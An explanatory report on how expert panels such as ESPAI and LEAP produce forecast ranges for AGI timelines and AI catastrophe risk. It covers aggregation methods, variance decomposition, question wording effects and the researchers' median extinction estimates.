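# Expert panels on AI timelines and risks: how their stated ranges are made, whether they persist, and what they tell us

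## What a panel's stated range can mean

Expert elicitation is the collection of experts' judgements as numbers, by a set procedure. Researchers use it for questions that no dataset can settle yet. Over the past decade, several groups have used it to ask when AI will reach some level of ability and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. They usually publish a central figure with a range around it. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives one such range. It comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Institute asked them when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional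 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and a 75% probability by 2065.

The natural reading is that AGI has an even chance of arriving between 2039 and 2065. That reading drops a condition. The Institute also asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert put it at 80%. The three years apply only in that case. Multiplying through gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the outright odds become even somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The sum is rough because it multiplies medians that may belong to different people.)

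Even with the condition restored, it is unclear whose uncertainty the figures describe. "A 25% probability by 2039" might be the probability a typical expert gives, the share of experts who expect AGI by 2039, or a point on a single curve that averages all the experts' answers. The Institute announced the numbers without explaining how it had combined the answers, and the choice of method can matter a great deal.

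### Four ranges from one panel

Suppose an organiser asks each of a panel's three members, Ana, Ben and Carla, when some milestone will arrive. Ana is sure it will come between 2030 and 2038 and spreads her probability evenly over those years. Ben does the same for 2030 to 2070, and Carla for 2050 to 2130. Real beliefs have peaks and tails, but even spreads make the arithmetic easy to check.

A credible interval is the span in which one person puts a given share of the probability. Ben puts a quarter of the probability before 2040 and a quarter after 2060, so his 50% credible interval is 2040 to 2060. Ana's is four years wide, from 2032 to 2036, and Carla's is forty, from 2070 to 2110.

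The interquartile range is the span that holds the middle half of respondents' answers. For dates, the answers are usually the respondents' medians, here 2034, 2050 and 2090. With three people, the simplest counting rule puts the quartiles at the lowest and highest answers, so the range is 2034 to 2090. This range measures only disagreement among respondents. If Ben became twice as unsure about his date but his median stayed at 2050, the range would not change.

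An organiser can also combine the three beliefs into one aggregate distribution and take an interval from it. A common method is the linear pool, which averages the respondents' probabilities at each date. Ana gives a 62.5% chance that the milestone will arrive by 2035, Ben gives 12.5% and Carla gives 0%, so the average is 25%. Ana and Ben are both certain that it will arrive by 2070 and Carla gives 25%, so the average is 75%. The middle half of the aggregate runs from 2035 to 2070, and its width reflects both each respondent's uncertainty and the disagreement between them.

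The confidence interval of the mean measures how precisely the sample estimates the average answer, and it narrows as more people respond. The average of the three medians is 2058. With three respondents, the usual 95% interval around it is too wide to be useful and starts in the past. If the organiser found 300 respondents, a hundred who think like Ana, a hundred like Ben and a hundred like Carla, the interval would shrink to 2055 to 2061, even though individuals would be no more certain and would disagree just as much.

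| Range | Three experts | 300 experts with the same views | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's 50% credible interval | 2040–2060 | 2040–2060 | One person's doubt |
| Interquartile range of the medians | 2034–2090 | 2034–2090 | Disagreement |
| Middle half of the aggregate distribution | 2035–2070 | 2035–2070 | Doubt and disagreement together |
| 95% confidence interval of the mean | 1986–2130 | 2055–2061 | Precision of the average |

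The experts' average probability that the milestone falls between 2055 and 2061 is only 7.5%, so reading that range as a forecast would be a serious mistake. The other three ranges are easier to confuse because all are centred on 2050, and a report could accurately print "2050" followed by any of them in brackets. Percentages of experts can be misread in a similar way. Two of the three experts have a median of 2050 or earlier, so "67% of experts expect it by 2050" is true, while the average probability they give to the milestone arriving by 2050 is 50%.

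*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), LEAP's founding paper, reports three different ranges for the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. The median answer was 18%. The middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, and the middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%. The third range, 9% to 28%, ran from the median of the experts' 25th percentiles to the median of their 75th percentiles. The 9% in the second range means that a quarter of the experts had a central estimate of 9% or less, while the 9% in the third means that the typical expert saw a one-in-four chance of 9% or less. The pooled range is the widest because it combines individuals' own uncertainty with disagreement between them, which by the paper's estimate account for 53% and 47% of the pooled variance.

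The 9%–28% range summarizes how unsure a typical panel member is. The paper warns against reading it as an ordinary confidence interval. It need not be any real person's credible interval either, since its two ends can come from different people. In their running text, Murphy and colleagues describe it as the chance that "the median expert gives" to a value, and the Institute's wording about 2039 and 2065 is much the same. The AGI range therefore most likely describes a typical expert's uncertainty too, though this is inferred only from house style. If so, it doesn't show how far the experts disagree. In the toy panel, a range of this kind would be 2040 to 2060, which is the same as Ben's and doesn't show how far Ana's and Carla's forecasts are from his.

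The same care is needed with the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the oldest of the AI surveys discussed here, which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run since 2016. Respondents give a few pairs of dates and probabilities, and analysts then fit a curve to each response and aggregate the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) drew a bar for each milestone from the 25% to the 75% point of the aggregate distribution. They noted in the caption that the bars show the participants' uncertainty, not the error in estimating it. Another of their charts has a band around the aggregate curve that is thinner for 2023 than for 2022. Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, so the thinner band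 is not in itself a sign that researchers were coming to agree. The survey had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, that increase alone would cut the band to about half its width.

A confidence interval also accounts only for chance variation among the people who answer, not for the possibility that those who decline think differently. In LEAP, 28% of the expert respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group and found that their main results barely changed. This suggests that imbalances in the traits they measured had little effect, but weighting cannot correct for differences in opinion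 unrelated to those traits.

### Consensus, persistence and calibration

The width of a panel's range, its persistence from report to report, and the knowledge behind it are three separate properties, although people often treat a narrow or persistent range as a sign that the experts know something.

Consensus means that the experts' answers are close to one another. Experts who agree can still be wrong or unsure. If three people each spread their probability evenly over 2030 to 2070, they agree completely, but each is very unsure.

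Persistence means that a stated range stays the same, or nearly so, from one report to the next.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. About one in five of the events given a 20% chance should occur, and about half of the 50% intervals should contain the true value. Checking this takes many resolved questions. The arrival of AGI is only one event, so whatever year it comes, it will be weak evidence of whether 2039 to 2065 was a well-judged range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

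Any one of the three can occur alone. Experts who read the same papers may all answer 2035 this year and 2045 next year, and be wrong both times. If their other forecasts are just as inaccurate, they have consensus without the other two. Ana, Ben and Carla could repeat their answers for a decade without listening to one another or to the news. Their interquartile range would stay at 2034 to 2090 even though they disagreed widely, and their record on questions that had been resolved might still be poor. The range could also persist if the panel's members were all replaced and the new members happened to split the same way.

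Forecasters can be calibrated without agreeing with each other or keeping a stable range. Suppose that in some town it rains on 10% of days with a west wind and 50% of days with an east wind, and the two winds are equally common, so it rains on 30% of days overall. One forecaster knows nothing about wind and says 30% every morning. Another checks the wind and says 10% or 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet they differ by 20 points every day, and the range between them is 10–30% on west-wind days and 30–50% on east-wind days. A good forecast of a single distant event should also change when relevant news comes in, so a range that never moves during a period full of news shouldn't count in a panel's favor.

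The forecaster who always says 30% is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella, so calibration is only part of what makes a forecast informative. Averaging the two forecasts also produces one that is not calibrated, even though both forecasters are. The average is 20% on days when it rains 10% of the time, and 40% on days when it rains 50% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting proved this effect in general in 2010, and Murphy and colleagues cite the proof as a caution about their own pooled distributions.

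### What the dates are dates of

Two ranges for "human-level AI" may differ because the experts differ or because the organisers asked about different things. ESPAI has two versions of its main question. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as Grace and colleagues define it, arrives once machines working without human help can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions include instructions to ignore work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". The HLMI question adds the assumption that science continues without major disruption.

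In theory, if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive with HLMI or very soon after. Even specialists misstate the difference between the two. Sarma and colleagues, in a text that language models drafted and researchers then revised, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents to leave deployment out.

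LEAP's AGI differs from both definitions. It excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost up to five times as much as a person, which makes it easier to reach than HLMI. But it also requires a product on the market, while HLMI requires only that the machine be feasible, so a median of 2050 for one can't be used as an estimate for the other.

### The panels

Besides ESPAI and LEAP, this report draws on two other AI panels. The first is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 on long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It brought together domain experts and superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments). The second is a Delphi study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In a Delphi study, anonymous experts answer a survey in rounds, see one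 another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own.

Recruitment differs a good deal between panels. ESPAI's organisers invited about 20,000 authors to the 2023 round without mentioning risk in the invitation, and 15% of those they contacted took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. LEAP's organisers sought people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and pay them $2,000 for a full year. LEAP had reached its ninth monthly wave by June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results. The XPT headcount below comes from the Longterm Wiki.

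| Panel | When | Who answered | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | Authors at leading AI conferences and journals: 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 | Separate questionnaire each time; three date–probability pairs per milestone |
| LEAP | Monthly since June 2025 | 339 experts over the first three waves, with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public | A standing panel answers five or six questions a month, with written reasons and prizes for accuracy |
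| XPT | 2022 | 169 superforecasters and domain experts | Teams discuss their forecasts and write up the arguments |
| MIT Delphi study | 2025 | Experts, anonymous to one another | Rounds of answers, with a chance to revise after seeing the others' reasons |

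## How many experts' answers become one range

The researchers who answered ESPAI typed three numbers into text boxes for each milestone. Analysts later drew curves from these answers, but the researchers never saw the curves. For HLMI in 2023, half of the researchers received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and wrote how many years it would take to reach each. The other half received three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and wrote a probability for each. Adamczewski tabulates the median answers as 5, 20 and 50 years in the first group and 10%, 30% and 50% in the second.

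Analysts choose how to fit curves to the experts' answers and how to merge those curves into a headline figure such as "50% by 2047".

### Fitting a curve to three points

The raw points are hard to combine because a respondent who named the year by which the chance reaches 90% hasn't directly given a chance for the next 40 years. The periods also run from the date of the survey, so "within 20 years" meant 2042 in one round and 2043 in the next. A full curve for each respondent gives a chance for every calendar year, so the answers can be combined.

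Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers whose form depends on two parameters. Suppose a respondent's points are (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), and F(t) is the fitted probability that the milestone arrives within t years. The fit chooses the parameters that minimise

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

The curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through two points exactly but will usually miss the third. Adamczewski noticed that in the worst cases it matches two points and badly misses an outer one. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Under squared error, this miss of ten percentage points counts the same as a miss from 50% to 60%, even though it raises the odds from nine to one to about five thousand to one.

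He tried a different measure of error, the log loss, which penalises such misses near 0% and 100% much more heavily. He also tried other standard families of curves and a flexible family of his own that passes through all three points. The individual curves improved, but the aggregate barely moved. He thinks this is because most of the original fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. The choice of fitting method therefore matters little for the published range, though it can matter for one respondent's curve.

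LEAP involves a similar step. Its members give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and Murphy and colleagues fit a beta distribution to them if the quantity has both a floor and a ceiling, as a percentage does, or a gamma distribution if it has only one. Everything below the 25th percentile or above the 75th is extrapolated, and Murphy and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable there.

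### Merging the curves

Let Fᵢ(t) be the probability that respondent i gives to arrival by year t, with n respondents in all. Grace and colleagues used the linear pool, which in symbols is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The median replaces the average with the middle value:

F(t) = median of F₁(t), F₂(t), …, Fₙ(t)

The geometric mean of odds works on odds instead of probabilities. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, since the event is a quarter as likely to happen as not. The method multiplies everyone's odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back:

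oᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(t) / [1 − Fᵢ(t)]

o(t) = [o₁(t) × o₂(t) × … × oₙ(t)]^(1/n)

F(t) = o(t) / [1 + o(t)]

When the answers are moderate, the methods give similar results. Extreme answers separate them, as an invented panel of three shows:

| Three experts' probabilities | Linear pool | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 50% | 27% | 20% | 23% |
| 0.1%, 20%, 50% | 23% | 20% | 6% |
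| 0%, 20%, 50% | 23% | 20% | 0% |
| 10%, 20%, 100% | 43% | 20% | 100% |
| 0%, 20%, 100% | 40% | 20% | Undefined |

The linear pool, which averages the experts' probabilities, hardly changes when one expert on a large panel moves from 10% to 0.1%, although that expert's odds have fallen by a factor of more than a hundred. It treats an answer of 0% like any other low number. One such answer among three keeps the pool at or below 67%, and one among a thousand lowers it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The median depends on how many answers fall on each side of it, not on how extreme the outer ones are. This protects it from extreme answers but can also make it unstable. If half the panel is near 0% and half near 100%, a few people changing their minds can move the median from one end to the other.

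With the geometric mean of odds, a single answer of 0% or 100% determines the result regardless of the other answers, and the result is undefined if both appear. A good argument for the method is that someone who answers 0.1% instead of 1% may have strong reasons, so ignoring the difference would throw information away. Adamczewski finds this appealing in theory, but only if the extreme answers should be taken at face value, and he worries that many of them are overconfident.

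The question doesn't matter in practice for the ESPAI data, because the method fails on them. In nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are too close to 0 or 1 to distinguish at a computer's numerical precision, and many respondents answered 0% or 100%. An analyst can avoid this problem by capping the answers, for instance by raising everything below 10% to 10% and lowering everything above 90% to 90%. Adamczewski tried several caps and found that this one gives roughly the same curve as the linear pool. He considers it severe, since half of the respondents had to name years for exactly 10% and 90%. The result also depends heavily on the cap, so he didn't use the method for his headline result.

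One could also combine respondents' 50% years instead of their probabilities. Dates have no upper limit, and a few respondents gave enormous numbers, which makes the mean useless. Among those who named years for FAOL, the mean wait for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, and the median was 70. The median of the years gives the same curve as the median of the probabilities. Adamczewski believed this to be a theorem but had no proof. It holds for an odd number of steadily rising curves, because the median probability for 2050 is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the respondents give at least 50% by 2050, which is the same as more than half having a 50% year of 2050 or earlier.

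Earlier surveys show that there is no settled way to combine experts' answers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) gives median answers, mean answers and aggregate forecasts side by side for five scenarios. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) contains curves drawn by taking the median of each fitted parameter across respondents. With two parameters, the medians can come from different people, so the curve may not resemble anyone's view.

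The toy panel of Ana, Ben and Carla shows how much the choice of method can change the result. Their median curve is the same as Ben's, so its middle half runs from 2040 to 2060, compared with 2035 to 2070 for the linear pool. It would stay the same if Carla made all her dates five hundred years later. Their geometric mean of odds is 0% until 2038, because Carla rules out any date before 2050. It is undefined from 2038 to 2050, when Ana is certain that the milestone has arrived and Carla is certain that it has not, and after that it is 100%.

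### What the choices did to the 2023 survey

Adamczewski made three changes that affect the numbers. He used his flexible curves, took medians, and merged the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions. He merged them, with equal weight for each question, because he considered the questions two wordings of nearly the same one. The table shows when each curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Curve | 20% | 50% | 80% |
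|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(For the middle FAOL figure, Grace and colleagues report 2116.)

These dates are enough to separate most of the effects, because the fitted curves matter little. The middle date moves from 2047 to 2073 mainly because FAOL is included. Adamczewski notes that his method and the original one give very similar median years when he analyses the two questions separately, so taking medians can't explain much of the 26-year shift.

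Adamczewski's merged curve reaches 80% by 2103, earlier than the original HLMI curve, because it takes medians. Merging the questions under the original method would have moved the 80% point later. In 2110 the original HLMI curve stands at 80% and the FAOL curve at 50%, so an equal blend of the two stands at 65%. Both changes delay the 20% point. Merging alone would put it somewhere between 2031 and 2051, and taking medians delays it further.

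The reason is how the answers are distributed. For FAOL in 2040 or 2060, a large majority gives very low probabilities and a minority gives high ones, which pulls the mean above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers cluster near 0% and near 100%. By 2500, most respondents are nearly certain that full automation will have arrived, but a sizeable group still gives it little chance, which lowers the mean. If a fifth of a panel thinks a milestone will essentially never arrive, a linear pool can't exceed 80% at any date. This is why the original FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

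Taking medians therefore narrows the forecast, even though no respondent has become more confident. The 20% and 80% points are 79 years apart on the original HLMI curve and 55 years apart on the merged one, although the merged data include the FAOL answers, which are more polarised than the HLMI answers.

No one knows which method is the most accurate for this kind of question, so 2048–2103 is not simply a correction of 2031–2110. Adamczewski rates his confidence that medians are an improvement as "very low" and says he chose them for convenience, because they give the same answer whether the analyst merges years or probabilities. His confidence in merging the two questions is moderate. The linear pool has an advantage for someone planning against surprises, since it keeps a minority's view in the forecast in proportion to its numbers. The difference between the two ranges shows how much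 an analyst's choices can change the result.

He is much surer that a report should show how widely the experts' answers vary. His median curve gives a 20% chance by 2048, and the middle half of the respondents' curves runs from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the median is 80% and the middle half runs from 25% to 100%. Part of this spread comes from the wording of the questions, which differed between respondents and affected their answers. But the spread was also large among people who answered the same question. Asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, 15% of respondents gave 4% or less and another 15% gave 75% or more.

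The respondents may not realise how far apart they are. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. Only 10% answered "a lot", and 44% answered "not much".

This spread is easy to miss in the original chart. A few randomly chosen individual curves appear in the background, but the most prominent feature is a shaded band showing the 95% bootstrap interval for the mean. To build such a band, an analyst randomly draws a sample as large as the original group of respondents, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst averages the sampled curves, repeats the process many times, and shades the middle 95% of the averages at each date.

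The band must be thin because so many people answered. Probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, so their standard deviation is largest, at 50 percentage points, when half the panel answers 0% and half answers 100%. Even then, dividing by the square root of 1,714, the number of people who answered on HLMI, gives a standard error of only 1.2 points, and the 95% band reaches 2.4 points either side of the mean. Adamczewski also drew a band holding 95% of the individual curves, which covers almost the entire chart. He believes that the earlier analysts understood their band correctly but that some casual readers may not have.

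### Separating doubt from disagreement

A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, splits the spread of a linear pool exactly into the experts' own doubt and the disagreement between them. Imagine drawing an expert at random and then drawing a date T at random from that expert's distribution. The variance of T, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

Var(T) = E[Var(T | expert)] + Var(E[T | expert])

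The first term, usually called the within-expert part, is the average of the experts' own variances. The second, usually called the between-expert part, is the variance of their means.

Three experts might give distributions with means of 2035, 2050 and 2080 and standard deviations of 5, 10 and 20 years. Their variances are 25, 100 and 400, which average 175. Their means average 2055 and differ from it by 20, 5 and 25 years. The squares of those differences are 400, 25 and 625, which average 350. If the experts are weighted equally, the combined distribution has a variance of 175 + 350 = 525, two thirds of which comes from their disagreement.

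If all three experts came to share a mean but kept their own uncertainty, the pool's standard deviation would fall from about 23 years to about 13. If instead their means still differed but each expert's standard deviation doubled, the within-expert variance would be 700, and disagreement would account for only a third of the total variance.

Across all the LEAP questions on which members could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance to individuals' own doubt and 51% to disagreement between members. The split varies by question and by forecast year. For the share of US work hours that generative AI assists, disagreement rose from 35% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 to 47% in forecasts for 2030. For the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, it fell from 59% for 2030 to 52% for 2040. Variance is sensitive to extreme values, and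 the tails of LEAP's fitted distributions are extrapolations, so a difference of a few points between two questions may mean little.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found much less disagreement. Economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for several US economic measures. The table shows how much of the variance in the economists' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, summed from the study's published components.

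| Outcome | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 16% | 20% |
| Labour force participation | 12% | 40% |
| Median household income | 7% | 32% |
| Unemployment rate | 16% | 25% |
| Wealth share of the richest tenth | 14% | 19% |

The rest is each economist's own uncertainty. In every row, disagreement makes up a larger share for 2050 than for 2030. The contrast with LEAP probably has to do with the subject. Official figures on growth and unemployment go back decades, and the survey displayed past data prominently, so economists had a common starting point. Nothing comparable exists for AI-discovered drugs. The two studies also asked for different percentiles, which affects the fitted tails, so the comparison is loose.

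Karger and colleagues then took the decomposition a step further, to find out what economists disagree about. They described three scenarios for AI by 2030, slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid one, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Each respondent gave a probability for each scenario, and a second set of economic forecasts on the assumption that the rapid one comes true. With some assumptions about the shape of the distributions, this let the researchers work out what each person must expect if progress is slow or moderate. (They dropped respondents whose answers couldn't fit together.) The variance of the economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030 then falls into four parts:

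| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| An economist's own doubt about growth, given the scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth, given the scenario | 16.1% |
| An economist's own doubt about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

On these figures, disagreement about what capable AI would do to growth matters about fifty times as much as disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that the speed of AI progress was the main source of disagreement about the economic future. The economists do disagree about how likely rapid progress is, with a quarter of them giving that scenario a probability of 6.7% or less and a quarter giving it 20% or more. But their median growth forecast was 3.3% under rapid progress and 2.5% overall, so a 13-point gap in the scenario's probability shifts expected growth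 by only about a tenth of a percentage point, which is very small compared with the total standard deviation of 1.5 points.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. "Rapid progress" bundles research, coding, creative work and robotics together, so two economists who both assume it may picture quite different machines. The calculation would then count their difference as a disagreement about economics. The researchers think the effect was limited, because the respondents' written reasons suggest that most of them read the scenarios in a similar way. Moderate misreading would still leave most of the fiftyfold gap.

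### Separate evidence and shared evidence

None of the merging methods above can produce a forecast more extreme than the most extreme expert answer. Whether this limit is appropriate depends on where the experts' answers come from.

Suppose the odds that some milestone arrives by 2040 start out even. One expert then learns a fact that is four times as likely to turn up if the milestone is coming by then as if it is not, and moves to odds of four to one, or 80%. Another expert also reports 80%. If the second expert learned the same fact, the pair know no more than either does alone, and the right combined forecast is 80%. If the second learned a separate fact of equal strength, the two facts together give odds of sixteen to one, or 94%. The linear pool, the median and the geometric mean of odds all return 80% in both cases. In general, when the experts' facts are independent once the outcome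 is given, the correct rule is

combined odds = starting odds × (o₁ / starting odds) × … × (oₙ / starting odds)

Forecasters use the term "extremising" for deliberately pushing a combined forecast away from the starting point. This improves the forecast when the experts have separate evidence, but it counts the same fact several times when they share evidence.

The example also explains Ranjan and Gneiting's finding that averaging calibrated forecasts gives an uncalibrated one. Both experts may be perfectly calibrated, yet when two separate facts lead them both to 80%, the event happens 94% of the time. Karger and colleagues cite the finding but still use the linear pool, because they wanted to show the full variety of views. They point out that a method built for calibration would remove the disagreement they wanted to measure.

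For dates, the same point applies to the width of the range. If a hundred calibrated experts are each unsure of a date by a standard deviation of 10 years, began with no firm expectation, and make independent errors, their central dates will also scatter around the true date by about 10 years. The within-expert variance is 100 and the between-expert variance is about 100, so the linear pool has a standard deviation of around 14 years. Yet the average of their central dates is accurate to about one year. The pool is far too wide in this case because it treats the experts' forecasts as competing alternatives instead of combining the separate information each expert has.

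Shared evidence changes this quickly. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average has a standard deviation of

σ × √([1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n)

If each expert's error has a standard deviation (σ) of 10 years and the errors are uncorrelated, averaging a hundred experts' answers reduces the error to one year. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 7.1 years, about the same as with two independent experts, and ten thousand experts would barely improve on that. Averaging doesn't remove the error the experts share. The bootstrap band doesn't include this error either, because each resample draws on the same respondents and so repeats their shared mistake.

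Members of an AI panel can come to share the same error in many ways. When Murphy and colleagues asked about work hours assisted by generative AI, they showed every member a current figure of 2%, taken from an early version of a study. A later version put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 2% lowered forecasts, it did so across the whole panel, and adding members would not have corrected the error. Karger and colleagues similarly suggest that forecasters in their own survey may have relied too heavily on the historical data they were shown.

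The written reasons from LEAP suggest that much of the disagreement comes from different readings of the same facts. One expert saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress in the next five years. Another called the progress over roughly the same period "qualitatively immense" and thought highly autonomous systems could follow. Neither had evidence the other lacked, so there is no reason to multiply their forecasts together. It is more sensible to use a linear pool, which gives a wide forecast that allows for either reading.

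Some panel members presumably do have evidence that others lack. An engineer at an AI company may have seen unreleased results, and an economist may know how slowly firms adopted earlier technologies. If such knowledge drove the forecasts, we might expect them to differ by profession. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and few were statistically significant. This is consistent with a panel working mostly from public information, but it could also occur if each group's private knowledge supported similar forecasts. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a record of whether the groups tend to make the same errors on resolved questions. Without that record, agreement among the four professions is a weak reason to narrow the range.

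## How wording and reporting change the answer

A larger panel can't average out the effect of a question's wording, because every member answers the same question. An organiser can measure the effect by giving different wordings to large random groups. The groups will be much alike, so a big difference between their answers must come from the wording. AI Impacts has built several such experiments into ESPAI. Some wordings moved the answer by decades, while others made no difference. In 2023, for example, Grace and colleagues showed half of the respondents a definition of AI safety research with an added example about biased AI systems, and the two halves gave the research the same priority.

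### Years or probabilities

Each ESPAI respondent either gives the years by which a milestone reaches set probabilities or gives the probabilities that it happens within set periods, and uses the same format throughout. Answers in both formats are points on the same curve of probability over time, but respondents who give probabilities consistently put milestones later.

Adamczewski shows this with the question of when machines will be able to do a retail salesperson's job better and more cheaply than people. One group of respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and about 85% of them chose 2043 or earlier. Another group was given the year 2043 and asked for the chance. If the two formats were interchangeable, about 85% of the second group would have answered at least 50%, and their median would have been well above 50%, but it was exactly 50%. For 2073, the second group's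 median was 90%, while more than 85% of the first group expected the chance to reach 90% before then.

Respondents who named years reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, and those who gave probabilities reached it after 34, which is 2040 and 2057 counting from the 2023 survey. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. Grace and colleagues found that naming years led to earlier dates in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

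They don't say what causes it. One possible cause is that someone asked for years has to name a date for a 90% chance even if she doubts the milestone will ever come, while someone asked for probabilities can write 0% for every period. This may matter for full automation, but it probably doesn't explain the retail result, since more than a quarter of the people asked about 2073 answered 100%.

### Tasks or occupations

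The gap between HLMI, which concerns tasks, and FAOL, which concerns occupations, is larger still. In the 2023 aggregate forecast, HLMI reached a 50% chance in 2047 and FAOL in 2116, 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022, and reportedly 56 years in 2024 (2042 and 2098).

Adamczewski's tables of raw answers from 2023 show the gap in both formats, so the curve fitting did not create it:

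| Answer | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for a 50% chance | 20 years | 70 years |
| Median chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Mean chance within 20 years | 35% | 12% |

The two sets of questions differ in their assumptions as well as their definitions. Only the HLMI questions told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents asked about FAOL could allow for wars or collapses, which would make their dates later. This can't account for much of the gap, though. Even if a major disruption ruled out full automation, respondents would have had to see about a 65% chance of one within 20 years to lower the mean from 35% to 12%.

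The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast the automation of four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and forecast that too, so they had just considered one of the hardest cases when they reached full automation. The HLMI question had no such lead-in, so its respondents may have pictured typical tasks, even though the definition covers every task. An experiment could test this by asking about the last task to be automated before asking about HLMI.

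Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. Respondents may see less connection between tasks and occupations than the organisers do.

They also made an indirect estimate by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they started working in it, then projecting that pace forward. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, for example, the rest would take another twenty. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for the earlier date, because each projection covers a single area of research, while HLMI and FAOL both depend on the slowest one.

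### Extinction and very small risks

ESPAI's questions about catastrophe produce much more similar answers. In 2023, each respondent received one of the first three questions in this table at random, and nearly everyone answered the fourth.

| Question | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% | 47% |
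| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 10% | 51% |
| Will AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 5% | 41% |
| If HLMI exists, will its long-run effect be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 5% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second answer should be no higher than the first. Its median is twice as high, but that exaggerates the inconsistency. Many respondents chose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other if a few answers change. The shares giving at least 10% differ by only four points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. Rounding also makes the medians look more alike than the answers were. The last question has the same median as the first, but the share giving at least 10% is nine points lower.

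AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance to extinction or something similar, whichever wording is used. It acknowledges that it is unclear what kind of outcome respondents had in mind. Some described other disasters in their comments, and a person who gives 5% to "extinction or disempowerment" may assign very little of that 5% to literal extinction.

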